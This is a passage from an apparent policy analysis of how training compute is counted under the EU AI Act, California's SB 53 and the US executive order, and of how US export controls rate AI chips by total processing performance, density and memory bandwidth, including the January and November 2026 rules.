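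The Commission leaves out public synthetic data because it may be indistinguishable from other public material. A developer that downloads a billion web pages cannot know which of them a chatbot wrote. But the exception depends on whether the data is publicly accessible, not on who made it, so the compute used to generate a dataset can stop counting once the dataset is made public. If a supplier generates a private dataset and sells it, the rule as worded covers the supplier's compute, which the buyer may be unable to measure.

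Erben and colleagues would exclude the compute used to generate reusable synthetic data and count only the compute used to train on it. They compare such data to human writing because a developer can store it and reuse it for quite different models. They add that an auditor would struggle to find out which model generated the data, and that the compute behind each useful example varies with the developer's standards, since one developer may keep the best of 10 responses and another the best of 100.

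The Commission's example of 100 samples deals with this last objection, at least for providers that generate their own data and keep records, but auditing remains difficult. Excluding synthetic data would make totals easier to calculate but, as Erben and colleagues acknowledge, it would also remove an activity that the recital names. SB 53 does not mention synthetic data, so a Californian developer has to decide whether generating it is part of the "training run".

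### Distillation and reused weights

Distillation trains a "student" model to imitate the outputs of a "parent" model, which is usually larger. The student can gain some of the parent's abilities with a fraction of the compute. Under the guidelines, the provider need not count the compute used to train the parent. If a company trains a parent with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and then a student with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, the student stays below the EU threshold, although the parent exceeds it. The guidelines do not separately address the compute used to generate the parent's outputs, but the rule on private synthetic data seems to cover it.

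Before the guidelines appeared, Pistillo and Villalobos found that neither the AI Act nor the executive order clarified how to treat reuse when the starting model was itself below the threshold. They estimated that distillation and similar techniques can reduce the compute needed by a factor of up to about 10, and recommended that both governments account for these savings when calculating totals. The Commission's exclusion does not account for them, but it is simple to apply because it avoids working out how much an auxiliary model's training contributes to the model that learns from it, which Erben and colleagues consider exceptionally difficult.

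The EU rule is stricter when a developer reuses a model's weights, for example by averaging the weights of several models or starting a new model from the weights of an old one. The provider must then include the compute that produced the reused weights. Erben and colleagues agree for averaged models, except that they would count a shared base model only once. For a new model assembled from complete existing ones, they would count only the largest total among the components. Combining ten models of 10^25 FLOP each would then give 10^25 FLOP, whereas adding them up, as the Commission's wording suggests, would give 10^26.

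They reason that such a combination mostly uses abilities its component models already have. They accept that the method could understate the total when a developer combines one large model with many slightly smaller ones, and suggest that regulators reconsider it if this becomes common.

Developers can also enlarge a trained model and continue training it. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that this saves between 20% and 76% of the compute. They found it unclear whether the earlier and later training counted together under the executive order. The Commission's rule on reused weights appears to resolve this question in the EU. In California, enlarging a model would probably be a "material modification".

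### Abandoned runs and evaluation

Before and during a large project, developers try out designs that never become part of the finished model. The European Commission's guidelines exclude compute that improves a model only through what people learn from it, such as exploratory research into better training methods. An abandoned run therefore counts if the developer carries over its weights, but not if they start again from fresh parameters.

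The boundary is less obvious for synthetic data. The compute used to generate rejected samples counts if they were by-products of a dataset the developer used, but not if the data-generation experiment failed completely and the developer discarded all its results. Erben and colleagues would also exclude abandoned runs, which they compare to the insights every developer takes from earlier work in the field.

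Purely diagnostic computation, including evaluations and red-teaming, is also outside the EU total. The word "purely" matters because test results can be used for training. If testers find prompts that make a model misbehave and the developer then trains on the model's responses, the computation that produced those responses has contributed to the finished model. The guidelines give no example of this kind. Erben and colleagues advise against exempting safety training in general, because safety methods can also improve capabilities and are often hard to separate from other training.

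SB 53 and the executive order do not mention abandoned runs or testing. A natural reading of "trained using" would exclude most of both, since the finished model did not learn from them.

Compute used to answer users after release does not count toward any of these totals, even though it can substitute for training compute. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the efficient amount of compute per answer usually reduces the training compute needed by about 99%. Two systems of similar ability could therefore have training totals that differ by a factor of 100.

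### Modification by a second company

Many companies build on a model that someone else trained, particularly when its weights are public. The AI Act does not specify when such a company takes on the duties of a provider. Under the guidelines, the company becomes the provider of the modified model if its modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For Llama 3.1-405B, which was trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the cut-off is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP.

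The Commission chose a relative test because the same change takes more compute on a larger model. Training Llama 3.1-405B on an extra billion tokens takes about 2.4 × 10^21 FLOP, roughly a hundred times as much as training a 4-billion-parameter model on the same data. A fixed threshold would let someone change a small model very extensively without becoming a provider.

Modifiers do not always know how much compute the original developer used. If they cannot reasonably be expected to know and cannot estimate it, the guidelines provide fallback values:

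- If the original model has systemic risk, the cut-off is a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.
- For any other general-purpose model, it is a third of 10^23, or about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP.

These values are usually stricter than the true figure. A modifier that could not estimate Llama's training compute would become a provider at about a quarter of the real cut-off. Modifiers therefore have a good reason to find out a model's training compute, and developers that keep it secret put companies that build on their models at a disadvantage.

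The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that companies that modify a model become providers only in exceptional cases, and the guidelines say that few modifications currently use as much as a third of the original model's training compute. A company that reaches that threshold has to document only its changes and new training data. But if the original model had systemic risk, the modified one is presumed to have it too, and the new provider must notify the Commission.

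It is not always clear who carried out a modification. When a customer fine-tunes a model through the developer's online service, the developer may keep control of the weights, which the Commission considers a potentially important factor. Work that a contractor does on the developer's behalf counts toward the developer's total.

The one-third test also fits imperfectly with the 10^25 threshold, because the guidelines do not specify who, if anyone, should notify the Commission when another company's modification takes a model past it. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and another independently adds 2 × 10^24, for a total of 1.1 × 10^25. The second company would not normally become a provider, because its modification used only 22% of the original compute, and the first company did not do the extra training. The one-third criterion is only indicative, however, and the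 Commission assesses individual cases.

California's vetoed SB 1047 would have set a fixed threshold for modifications. It would have covered a new model made by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million. This compute threshold is 30% of the training compute of an original model trained with 10^26 operations, close to the EU's one-third threshold, but only 3% for a model trained with 10^27.

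SB 53 contains no such figure. It counts material modifications that "the developer" applies to an earlier foundation model, which leaves it unclear whether a company modifying another developer's model must also count the compute used to train the original. If so, a start-up that uses 10^22 FLOP to fine-tune an open model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP would have its own frontier model; otherwise, its total would be far below the threshold.

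### Two ways to estimate the total

The European Commission lets providers estimate training compute by any method that is accurate enough, and describes two. The hardware-based approach multiplies the number of chips, their running time, their peak speed and their utilisation (C = N × L × H × U). In one of the Commission's examples, training a language model takes 370,000 hours of Nvidia H100 chip time. At a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s and an assumed utilisation of 50%, the training compute is about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. A developer that uses several types of chip takes a weighted average of their peak speeds. If the number of chips changes during the run, the developer calculates the compute for each period and adds up the results.

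Utilisation is usually the least certain of the four numbers. Erben and colleagues give a typical range of 20% to 60% for language models. A developer that assumed 50% when its chips achieved 35% would overstate the total by 43%. The peak speed must also match the number format used in training, because chips run faster when numbers are stored in fewer bits. Each operation counts equally toward the total, whatever the format.

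The architecture-based approach multiplies the number of passes through the model by the operations in each pass. For dense large language models, in which every parameter handles every token, this gives the rule of thumb C ≈ 6 × P × D. Of the six operations per parameter per token, four belong to the backward pass. Two of these calculate how the error depends on each layer's inputs, so that the correction can reach earlier layers, and the other two calculate how it depends on the parameters themselves. Parameters that a developer freezes during fine-tuning don't require the last two, so they need only about four operations per token.

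The formula needs adjusting for mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only some of the parameters. Erben and colleagues count only these active parameters. If a tenth of a model's parameters are active, counting all of them would overstate the total tenfold. The formula also leaves out the computation that relates each token to the others in a text, which grows with the length of the text. The omission makes little difference for Llama 3.1-405B, which Meta trained mainly on passages of about 8,000 tokens. A detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP, about 6% more than the short formula.

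A footnote in the guidelines gives a test for when a model is large enough that this extra work can be ignored, but the test seems to contain a mistake. It requires the number of parameters to be significantly more than a twelfth of the number of tokens in the context. Even for a context of 131,000 tokens, a twelfth is only about 11,000, and any modern language model has far more parameters than that. The 2020 paper on scaling laws that the Commission cites instead compares a twelfth of the context length with the model's width, meaning how many numbers represent each token inside the model.

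A hardware-based estimate counts everything the chips did, including work that the law excludes. One example is recomputation, in which the chips discard intermediate results to save memory and calculate them again later. Repeating the whole forward pass raises the work from six operations per parameter per token to eight, but the guidelines do not require counting the extra two. An architecture-based estimate can leave them out and can treat each training stage separately, although it requires details that many developers keep secret.

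#### The 30% allowance

An estimate must be accurate, in the provider's best judgement, to within 30% of the reported figure. If a provider reports 10^25 FLOP, the true total could be anywhere from 7 × 10^24 to 1.3 × 10^25. For any reported figure between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25, the true total could be on either side of the 10^25 threshold. Providers must document their method, assumptions and uncertainties. Notifications give the total to two significant figures.

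The allowed margin is tight given how much the two methods can differ. Erben and colleagues compared them on 23 models in Epoch AI's data and found that the results differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, with a wide spread. They recommend that developers report both estimates and use the geometric mean, the square root of their product, which would be within about 18% of each estimate in the average case. The Commission requires only one estimate, so a provider near the threshold can choose between two reasonable methods that may place it on opposite sides, as long as it believes its estimate is within the allowed margin.

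### An example near 10^26

Suppose a developer pre-trains a dense model with 300 billion parameters on 30 trillion tokens. The architecture formula gives 6 × (3 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 5.4 × 10^25 FLOP. Reinforcement learning, including generating the model's attempts, takes another 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP, and producing private synthetic data takes 0.3 × 10^25 FLOP.

| What counts | Total in FLOP | Above 10^26? |
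|---|---|---|
| Pre-training only | 5.4 × 10^25 | No |
| Pre-training and reinforcement learning | 9.9 × 10^25 | No |
| Both, plus synthetic data generation | 1.02 × 10^26 | Yes |

In the EU, the total is 1.02 × 10^26 because the synthetic data is private. If it were public, the total would be 9.9 × 10^25. The difference has no legal consequence there, since both figures are about ten times the 10^25 threshold.

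Under California's SB 53, the developer must count pre-training and reinforcement learning, which together come to 9.9 × 10^25 operations, just below the threshold. Whether the model exceeds the threshold and qualifies as a frontier model depends on whether the computation used to generate synthetic data also counts, which SB 53 does not address. The developer could argue that generating data is preparation, like collecting web pages, while the state could argue that the model was "trained using" that computation. The statute supports either reading.

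The uncertainty would have been greater while Executive Order 14110 was in force, because its wording also left unclear whether reinforcement learning counted. The total could therefore have been anywhere from 5.4 × 10^25 to 1.02 × 10^26.

The synthetic data that pushes the total over the threshold makes up only 3% of it, a tenth of the error the Commission allows. SB 53 has no error allowance. If California adopted the EU's reporting format, the larger total would round to 1.0 × 10^26, which is not above the threshold.

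How a rule treats reinforcement learning could make a larger difference. Generating a token takes two operations per parameter, and updating the model on it takes six. If each generated token is used in exactly one update, generation accounts for a quarter of the 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP. A rule that counted only parameter updates would then put the model's total at about 8.8 × 10^25, clearly below the threshold.

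## How export controls rate the performance of a chip

US export controls rate a chip by its peak speed, weighted by the number of bits in each operation. A training compute total, by contrast, counts every operation equally, whether its numbers take up 16 bits or 4. An exporter can calculate the chip's rating before anyone uses it for training.

The rating is part of entry 3A090 of the Commerce Control List, the US list of goods whose export may need a licence. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security created the entry in October 2022 and has revised it several times since.

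### Total processing performance

The technical notes to 3A090 give this formula for total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. A multiply-accumulate computes A × B + C, which makes up most of the arithmetic in a neural network. The formula includes a 2 because the multiplication and the addition count as separate operations. Manufacturers count them the same way, so the speed on a chip's data sheet, in trillions of operations per second, is normally 2 × MacTOPS. The bit length is that of the longest input to the multiplication. If a chip has several processing units, the exporter adds up their TPPs.

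Most AI chips can work in several number formats, and a chip is rated by the highest TPP it reaches in any of them. Many chips can also skip zeros in suitably arranged data, which lets manufacturers advertise twice the ordinary speed. The notes exclude this "sparse" figure and use the speed for dense data.

Nvidia's H200 has a dense peak of 989.5 trillion operations per second at 16 bits:

989.5 × 16 = 15,832

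At 8 bits the chip is twice as fast, but each operation counts half as much, so the TPP is again 15,832. Using the sparse figure by mistake would give 31,664.

AMD's MI325X performs about 1,300 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, so its TPP is about 1,300 × 16 = 20,800. AMD's unrounded figure of 1,307.4 trillion gives a TPP of 20,918, and the difference matters for one of the rules below. Nvidia's newer B200 performs 2,250 trillion, for a TPP of 36,000.

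Because TPP multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of its operations, the rating stays the same across formats only if halving the bits doubles the speed. Nvidia's B300, in the version sold in its GB300 racks, performs about 5,000 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 15,000 trillion at 4 bits, which gives TPP values of 40,000 and 60,000. The highest value counts, so the chip's legal rating is 60,000, even for a customer who never uses the 4-bit format.

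### Performance density and the control levels

Performance density is TPP divided by the "applicable die area" in square millimetres. A die is the piece of silicon that carries the circuits, and a chip package can hold several. The applicable area covers logic dies made with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional kind used in advanced processes. It excludes memory dies and logic dies made with older, flat transistors. The H200 has a TPP of 15,832 and a die area of 814 square millimetres, so its performance density is about 19.4.

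The Bureau set the following levels for data-centre chips in October 2023:

| Tier | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 or more, but below 4,800 | 1.6 or more, but below 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 or more, but below 5.92 |

A chip falls into a tier if it meets both conditions in any one row. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) later revised the wording of 3A090.a but kept these numbers. The summary of the Bureau's most recent rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), mentions no change to them.

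Density matters because a buyer can replace one large chip with several small ones. If a designer cut an H200 die into four equal chips, each would have a TPP of 3,958, under the 4,800 threshold, but the same density as before, so all four would still fall into the higher tier. To avoid every row of the table, the designer would need to cut the die into ten pieces, each with a TPP of about 1,583, and ten chips are harder to connect and program than one.

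The levels are more lenient for chips that are neither designed nor marketed for data centres, which fall under 3A090 only if their TPP is at least 4,800. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card, exceeded that with a TPP of about 5,300. Nvidia then produced the RTX 4090 D for China, with some processing units switched off and a TPP of about 4,700. A data-centre chip with the same TPP and density would have been in the higher tier, because the density was well above 5.92.

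### Three limits and the chips designed to fit them

#### October 2022: speed and interconnect bandwidth

The first version of 3A090 set a threshold of 4,800 for a chip's speed multiplied by its bit length, a measure later named TPP. It covered only chips that could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more, counting both directions. The second condition limited the rule to chips suited to large clusters, where thousands of processors constantly pass results to one another.

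Nvidia's A100, the leading chip of the previous generation, had a TPP of 4,992 and a link speed of exactly 600 GB/s, so both thresholds were set at or just below its performance. Entry 3A991.p, which imposed less strict controls, started at only 8 trillion operations per second, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022).

A chip was controlled only if it met both conditions, so Nvidia could avoid the controls by changing one. It sold China the A800, an A100 with its links slowed to 400 GB/s, and later the H800, a similar variant of the H100. Both kept the full 16-bit speed of the originals. The slower links hindered large training runs, but software could recover part of the loss. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s and reserved 20 of the 132 processing blocks on each chip for managing communication.

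#### October 2023: performance density

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced the old control paragraphs with the two tiers in the table above. It also replaced the interconnect condition with density as the second measure, so the A800 and H800 became subject to control on speed alone.

The rule also extended the licence requirement beyond China and Macau to other countries that the United States associates with arms embargoes, missile proliferation or national security concerns. The Bureau would presume denial for Macau and for countries under a US arms embargo, including China. It would presume approval for most other destinations, unless the buyer's headquarters or parent company was in an embargoed country. Exporters of lower-tier chips could use a new procedure in which they notified the Bureau before shipping.

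Nvidia responded with the H20. It used the same design as the H100, with its peak speed cut to 148 trillion operations per second at 16 bits:

148 × 16 = 2,368

Divided by 814 square millimetres, that gives a density of about 2.9. The chip passed under every line:

- A TPP of 2,368 is below 4,800, the level at which a chip falls into the higher tier whatever its density.
- It exceeds 1,600, but the higher tier then requires a density of 5.92.
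- The lower tier starts at a TPP of 2,400 for chips with a density of 2.9. The H20 is 32 short.
- At a TPP between 1,600 and 2,400, the lower tier requires a density of 3.2.

The H20 would have fallen into the lower tier with two trillion more operations per second. The controls no longer limited interconnect speed, and Nvidia gave the chip 900 GB/s links, the same as the H100's.

| Nvidia chip | TPP | Performance density | Link speed (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
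|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | 2,039 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | 2,039 |
| H100 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 900 | 3,350 |
| H800 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 400 | 3,350 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | 4,000 |
| H200 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 900 | 4,800 |

#### From December 2024: memory bandwidth

Memory bandwidth is the speed at which a chip exchanges data with its memory. The H20 had higher memory bandwidth than the H100, but neither TPP nor performance density measured it.

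In December 2024 the Bureau added paragraph 3A090.c for high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory chips that sit beside an AI processor. Its metric is bandwidth divided by area, with a limit of 2 GB/s per square millimetre. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence to send China the H20 or any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. The published levels did not change. That summer the government agreed to grant licences for the H20.

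Press reports put the new memory bandwidth threshold at 1,400 GB/s. Nvidia's next proposed chip for China, the RTX 6000D, reportedly had a bandwidth of 1,398 GB/s.

### The January 2026 rule

In December 2025 President Trump announced that the United States would allow sales of the H200 and MI325X to China in exchange for a 25% fee to the government, according to an analysis on JD Supra. The export part of that policy took effect on 15 January 2026. Jeffrey Kessler, the Under Secretary who heads the Bureau, argued that sales under controlled conditions would strengthen the American technology industry (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026).

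The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) kept the 3A090 levels but changed how officials review licence applications for chips that exceed them. Exporting a controlled chip to China or Macau still requires a licence. Officials now consider the application case by case if the chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 GB/s. Otherwise, they still presume denial.

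The H200 has a TPP of 15,832 and a memory bandwidth of 4,800 GB/s, both well below the limits. The MI325X has a TPP of 20,918, less than half a percent below the limit, and a memory bandwidth of 6,000 GB/s. The B200 exceeds both limits, with a memory bandwidth of about 8,000 GB/s.

The memory figure is the "total DRAM bandwidth". DRAM is the ordinary type of working memory, and the figure covers memory both inside and outside the chip's package. It excludes bandwidth to memory that the chip reaches over its links to other devices if that bandwidth already counts as interconnect bandwidth. The rule sets no maximum for interconnect bandwidth, so a designer could in principle move some memory traffic into that category. Officials would at least see the interconnect figure, because applicants must report it.

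#### Testing and the volume cap

An independent laboratory must review every shipment before it leaves the United States. The laboratory may test a representative sample it chooses from each batch. It must have its headquarters in the United States, carry out the tests there and have no financial stake in the sale beyond its fee. It must confirm that the chip's TPP, memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth and in-package memory capacity do not exceed the values in the application. Applicants must also state the chip's peak power consumption, but the laboratory does not have to confirm it.

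The rule also limits volume. Its introduction caps shipments of a product to China and Macau at 50% of the amount shipped to customers for use in the United States. The binding text applies the 50% cap to aggregate TPP, counted from the product's first commercial shipment in the United States. For a single model, both versions give the same limit because every unit has the same TPP. If a company had shipped 400,000 H200s to American customers, it could send up to 200,000 to China and Macau under either version. The limits would differ if an exporter could pool several models, because it could then send more of the slower chips for the same total TPP.

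The cap makes it harder to sell another chip made only for China, as the H20 was. Because the cap is half of a chip's American sales, it would be zero for such a chip. According to its summary, the rule also covers only chips that were commercially available in the United States when it was published.

A chip that meets both technical limits can still fail for reasons unrelated to its performance. Exporters must also show that the sales will not delay American orders or divert manufacturing capacity from American users. They have to describe the buyer's physical security, obtain its procedures for screening customers and list certain foreign users who will have remote access.

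The easier review applies only to exports from the United States. Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) notes that applications for shipments from other countries still face a presumption of denial. To get the easier review, a company that makes its chips in Taiwan has to bring them to the United States before sending them to China.

#### The tariff of the same week

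Bringing the chips into the country exposes them to a 25% import tariff that President Trump proclaimed on 14 January 2026. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) describes the tariff as applying to semiconductors with the same performance thresholds. The two measures do use the same quantities, but the export rule sets maximums and the tariff sets two narrow bands:

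| Measure | Export rule | Tariff, first band | Tariff, second band |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPP | Below 21,000 | Above 14,000 and below 17,500 | Above 20,800 and below 21,100 |
| Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Below 6,500 | Above 4,500 and below 5,000 | Above 5,800 and below 6,200 |
| Chip that fits | Both | H200 | MI325X |

AMD's unrounded speed for the MI325X gives a TPP of 20,918, which puts the chip inside the second band. The rounded TPP, exactly 20,800, would put it just outside. A chip with a TPP of 18,000 could qualify for case-by-case review without being subject to the tariff. One with a TPP of 21,050 and 6,000 GB/s of memory bandwidth would be subject to the tariff and still face a presumption of denial. The tariff also exempts chips for several domestic purposes, including use in American data centres, so it mainly collects the announced 25% on chips passing through to China.

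### Adding up TPP across many chips

A rating for single chips does not limit how many a buyer can collect. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, one of the Biden administration's last measures, used total TPP to set such a limit. The Bureau of Industry and Security presented the rule as a way to regulate the spread of the most advanced models and of large clusters of chips. It would have capped imports by a middle group of countries at 790 million TPP per country through 2027, equal to about 50,000 H100s. An exemption for small orders allowed each buyer 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s. The rule also controlled the weights of some unpublished models trained with 10^26 operations or more.

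The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and formally rescinded most of it in November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the November rule also requires exporters to get a licence if they know that controlled chips will go to a data centre, in any location, that provides a total of more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or an embargoed country, including China.

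A limit of 12 million TPP allows about 758 H200s or 333 B200s. It allows 200 B300s under the chip's 4-bit rating, but would have allowed 300, or 50% more, under the 8-bit rating. The permitted size of a data centre can therefore depend on which number format is used to rate its chips.

Before the Bureau of Industry and Security issued its interim final rule on remote access, Chinese companies could rent access abroad to chips they could not import. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, traces this gap to a 2009 opinion in which the Bureau decided that supplying computing capacity over a network was not an export. The Bureau reaffirmed that position in 2014.

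The new threshold also covers "linked data centers", which share work and data as one system, so an operator cannot stay under 12 million by dividing a customer's chips among several connected buildings. Recommendation systems for online shops and social media are exempt, although they have the same TPP as any other system with the same chips. Data centres that already provided more than 12 million had 90 days to obtain a licence.

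Apart from remote access, the rule requires licences for controlled chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because buyers there might pass them on. American-owned buyers are exempt if the exporter reports the sale.

### What peak speed leaves out

TPP measures how fast a chip could calculate if it never had to wait for data. How much this speed matters depends on the task. The H20, for example, has only 15% of the H100's TPP but is faster for some kinds of inference.

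A model with 70 billion parameters, each stored in 8 bits, takes up 70 gigabytes. To produce one token for one user, the chip has to read all the parameters from memory. At the H20's 4,000 GB/s this takes 17.5 milliseconds, which limits the chip to about 57 tokens per second. The H100, at 3,350 GB/s, is limited to about 48. The arithmetic takes the H20 only about half a millisecond, so faster arithmetic would not raise its limit.

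Arithmetic speed matters more when the chip serves many users at once, because it can read the parameters once and use them for every user's next token. With about 37 simultaneous users, the H20's arithmetic takes as long as its memory reads, and adding users no longer raises its output. The H100 reaches that point at about 300 users, beyond which it can produce nearly seven times as many tokens per second as the H20, in line with the ratio of their TPPs. (These figures ignore the memory that each user's conversation takes up. Including it would favour the H20, which has more memory.) Training also involves a lot of arithmetic for each read from memory, so TPP is a better guide to a chip's value for training than for inference.

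Networking matters most when many chips work on one job. The A800 and A100 have the same TPP, but a large cluster of A800s spends more time waiting for data to move between chips. The published control levels have not reflected this difference since 2023.

Software can cancel out an advantage in peak speed. The MI325X has a TPP about a third higher than the H200's, but if a developer's code achieves 40% of the peak on an H200 and 30% on an MI325X, the two chips do almost the same amount of work. These percentages vary between developers and improve as programmers adapt their code, so they would be hard to build into an export-control rating.

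A buyer can compensate for a low rating by using more chips. Seven H20s have a higher combined TPP than one H100, although they cost more, use more power and need more communication. The 2023 levels do not limit how many such chips a buyer may import. The 50% cap of January 2026 does limit numbers, but the limit rises with American sales and has no fixed maximum.

### The case for a simple rating

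An exporter can usually calculate TPP from one line of a data sheet. The technical notes base the calculation on the highest speed the manufacturer claims, so a company cannot easily report a lower speed to the government than it advertises to customers. A chip's TPP is also the same for every buyer and every program. A rating based on how well a chip trained a particular model would depend on who wrote the software, and would need revising whenever models changed.

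Companies have asked for simpler controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security received 43 relevant comments on the 2022 controls. One commenter complained that only a small group of experts could fully understand them, and that other companies might block legitimate exports out of caution. Another warned that the rules affected tens of millions of components and other items, and a third argued that simpler controls would work better. The Bureau disagreed that so few people could understand the controls, but it rewrote 3A090 partly to make the calculations easier.

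The drawback of a clear limit is that designers can build chips to fall just within it. The A800, the H800 and the H20 each stayed just inside a published limit while keeping the capabilities it did not measure. A simple rating can also become outdated. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), the Bureau abandoned an earlier measure for whole computers that year because it could not keep up with changes in their design. That measure had rated systems built from cheap, widely available processors as equal to specialised machines of much greater military importance.

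Adding a memory bandwidth limit, as the January 2026 rule does, seems a reasonable compromise. TPP and memory bandwidth cover the main constraints on training and inference, and both are on a chip's data sheet. An interconnect limit would use a third published figure and make it harder to build large clusters from permitted chips. Further measures would probably add more work for exporters than protection against new designs.

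A factory that makes chips to a customer's design may not know their TPP, so since January 2025 the rules have presumed that advanced logic chips belong in 3A090.a unless an approved designer vouches for them or the manufacturer can rebut the presumption in another way. For example, the manufacturer could show that the finished chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors, which a factory can estimate from the area of the die and the density of its own process. According to Morrison Foerster, the November 2026 rule narrowed these options, depending on where the designer or its parent company is based.

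A laboratory cannot verify a finished chip's TPP by running a test program alone, because TPP is a theoretical maximum and a test program always runs somewhat slower. If a sample reaches 700 trillion operations per second, the laboratory knows that the peak is at least that high, but not that it is below the declared figure. The laboratory can instead calculate the peak from the chip's design. An H200 has 528 units for matrix arithmetic, each of which performs 512 multiply-accumulates per clock cycle at 16 bits. At 1.83 billion cycles per second, and with two operations per multiply-accumulate, the peak is about 989 trillion operations per second. To rely on this figure, the laboratory has to confirm the number of active units and the clock speed, and establish that the buyer cannot raise either after delivery. The January 2026 rule requires the laboratory to have the necessary expertise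 but does not prescribe a method.

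## Converting between training totals, chip ratings and cluster sizes

A training threshold counts a 4-bit multiplication and a 16-bit multiplication as one operation each, while the export rating TPP weights each operation by its bit length. Converting between them requires knowing the number format used in the training run, which neither figure includes.

The US remote-access rule of November 2026 sets a limit of 12 million TPP for data centres that serve Chinese companies. If the chips work with 16-bit numbers, this equals a peak of 7.5 × 10^17 FLOP/s, and a run of 10^25 FLOP at 40% utilisation would take about 386 days. At 8 bits, the same chips would still have a TPP of 12 million, but they could perform twice as many operations per second and finish in 193 days.

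Dividing TPP by the bit length can also give the wrong speed. Nvidia's B300 has a TPP of 60,000, which is based on its 4-bit mode. Dividing that by 8 gives 7,500 trillion 8-bit operations per second, but the chip's real 8-bit peak is about 5,000 trillion.

The two methods serve different purposes. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, recommends in its *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute that all operations be counted equally, because their total number is the main driver of a model's capabilities. The European Commission (2025) also tells providers to ignore precision when counting. Export officials, by contrast, want one rating for a chip that can work in several formats.

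### Number formats

A floating-point number uses one bit for its sign, some for the exponent and the rest for the significant digits. The exponent sets the range of possible sizes. BF16, a common 16-bit training format, has eight exponent bits and seven for the digits. One widely used 8-bit format has four exponent bits and three for the digits. A 4-bit number can take at most 16 different values.

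Storing numbers in fewer bits saves memory and lets a chip do more calculations at once. According to NVIDIA (2022), the H100 is twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16 and needs half the memory for the data. But rounding errors are larger, and some values become too large or too small to store. NVIDIA's later Blackwell chips reduce the problem by giving each block of 32 numbers its own scaling factor.

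Counting 8-bit and 16-bit operations equally is reasonable if they contribute about the same amount to training, which seems roughly true when training remains stable. *Low precision training* describes a 12-billion-parameter model that Nvidia trained in a 4-bit format in 2025, using no more tokens than it would have needed in 8 bits. However, *To FP8 and Back Again* (2024) warns that failed runs and extra tuning can outweigh the time saved by 8-bit training. It also finds no intrinsic benefit in smaller formats, so developers adopt them only to cut costs.

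Developers often keep the numeric format secret. In *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles*, Epoch AI could not determine it for many prominent recent models. The Kempner Institute's *Characterization and Mitigation of Training Instabilities in Microscaling Formats* mentions reports that Meta's Llama 4 and Cohere's Command A used 8-bit training. Many runs also mix formats, doing most of the arithmetic in a shorter one and keeping sensitive values in a longer one.

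The secrecy makes outside estimates less certain. Suppose analysts know that a developer used 50,000 H100s for 60 days, and assume 40% utilisation. The total is about 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP if the run used 16-bit numbers and 2.1 × 10^26 if it used 8-bit numbers.

### Dense, sparse and integer speeds

Manufacturers also differ in which peak speed they advertise. NVIDIA's product page for the H100 lists 1,979 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and 3,958 trillion at 8 bits. These are sparse figures, which are twice the dense ones, according to the University of Tübingen's *H100* page. Qualcomm (2025) uses dense figures for its products because they are more realistic. Comparing the two companies' headline numbers would therefore overstate NVIDIA's relative speed by a factor of two.

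Another factor of two comes from counting conventions. Chip specifications count a multiply-add as two operations, but Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* notes that some profilers (programs that measure a computer's work) count it as one.

The H100's peak is the same whether or not a rule includes integer operations, because the chip is equally fast with 8-bit integers and 8-bit floating-point numbers. The rule's scope matters more for chips that support only one of the two. The distinction between integer and floating-point operations is also becoming less clear. Kepner (2026) reports that many leading AI chips offer only low precision and emulate high-precision arithmetic with many low-precision operations, including 8-bit integer operations.

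This raises the question of which operations to count. For example, a program can multiply two 16-bit integers by splitting each into 8-bit halves and performing four 8-bit multiplications. The developer could report one multiplication or four. Weighting each operation by its bit length still gives different totals, 16 for the single multiplication and 32 for the four. The EU's definition covers operations "involving floating-point numbers", which arguably includes an imitated floating-point operation but not the integer operations used to imitate it. A counter on the chip would record only the integer operations.

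### The American cluster threshold

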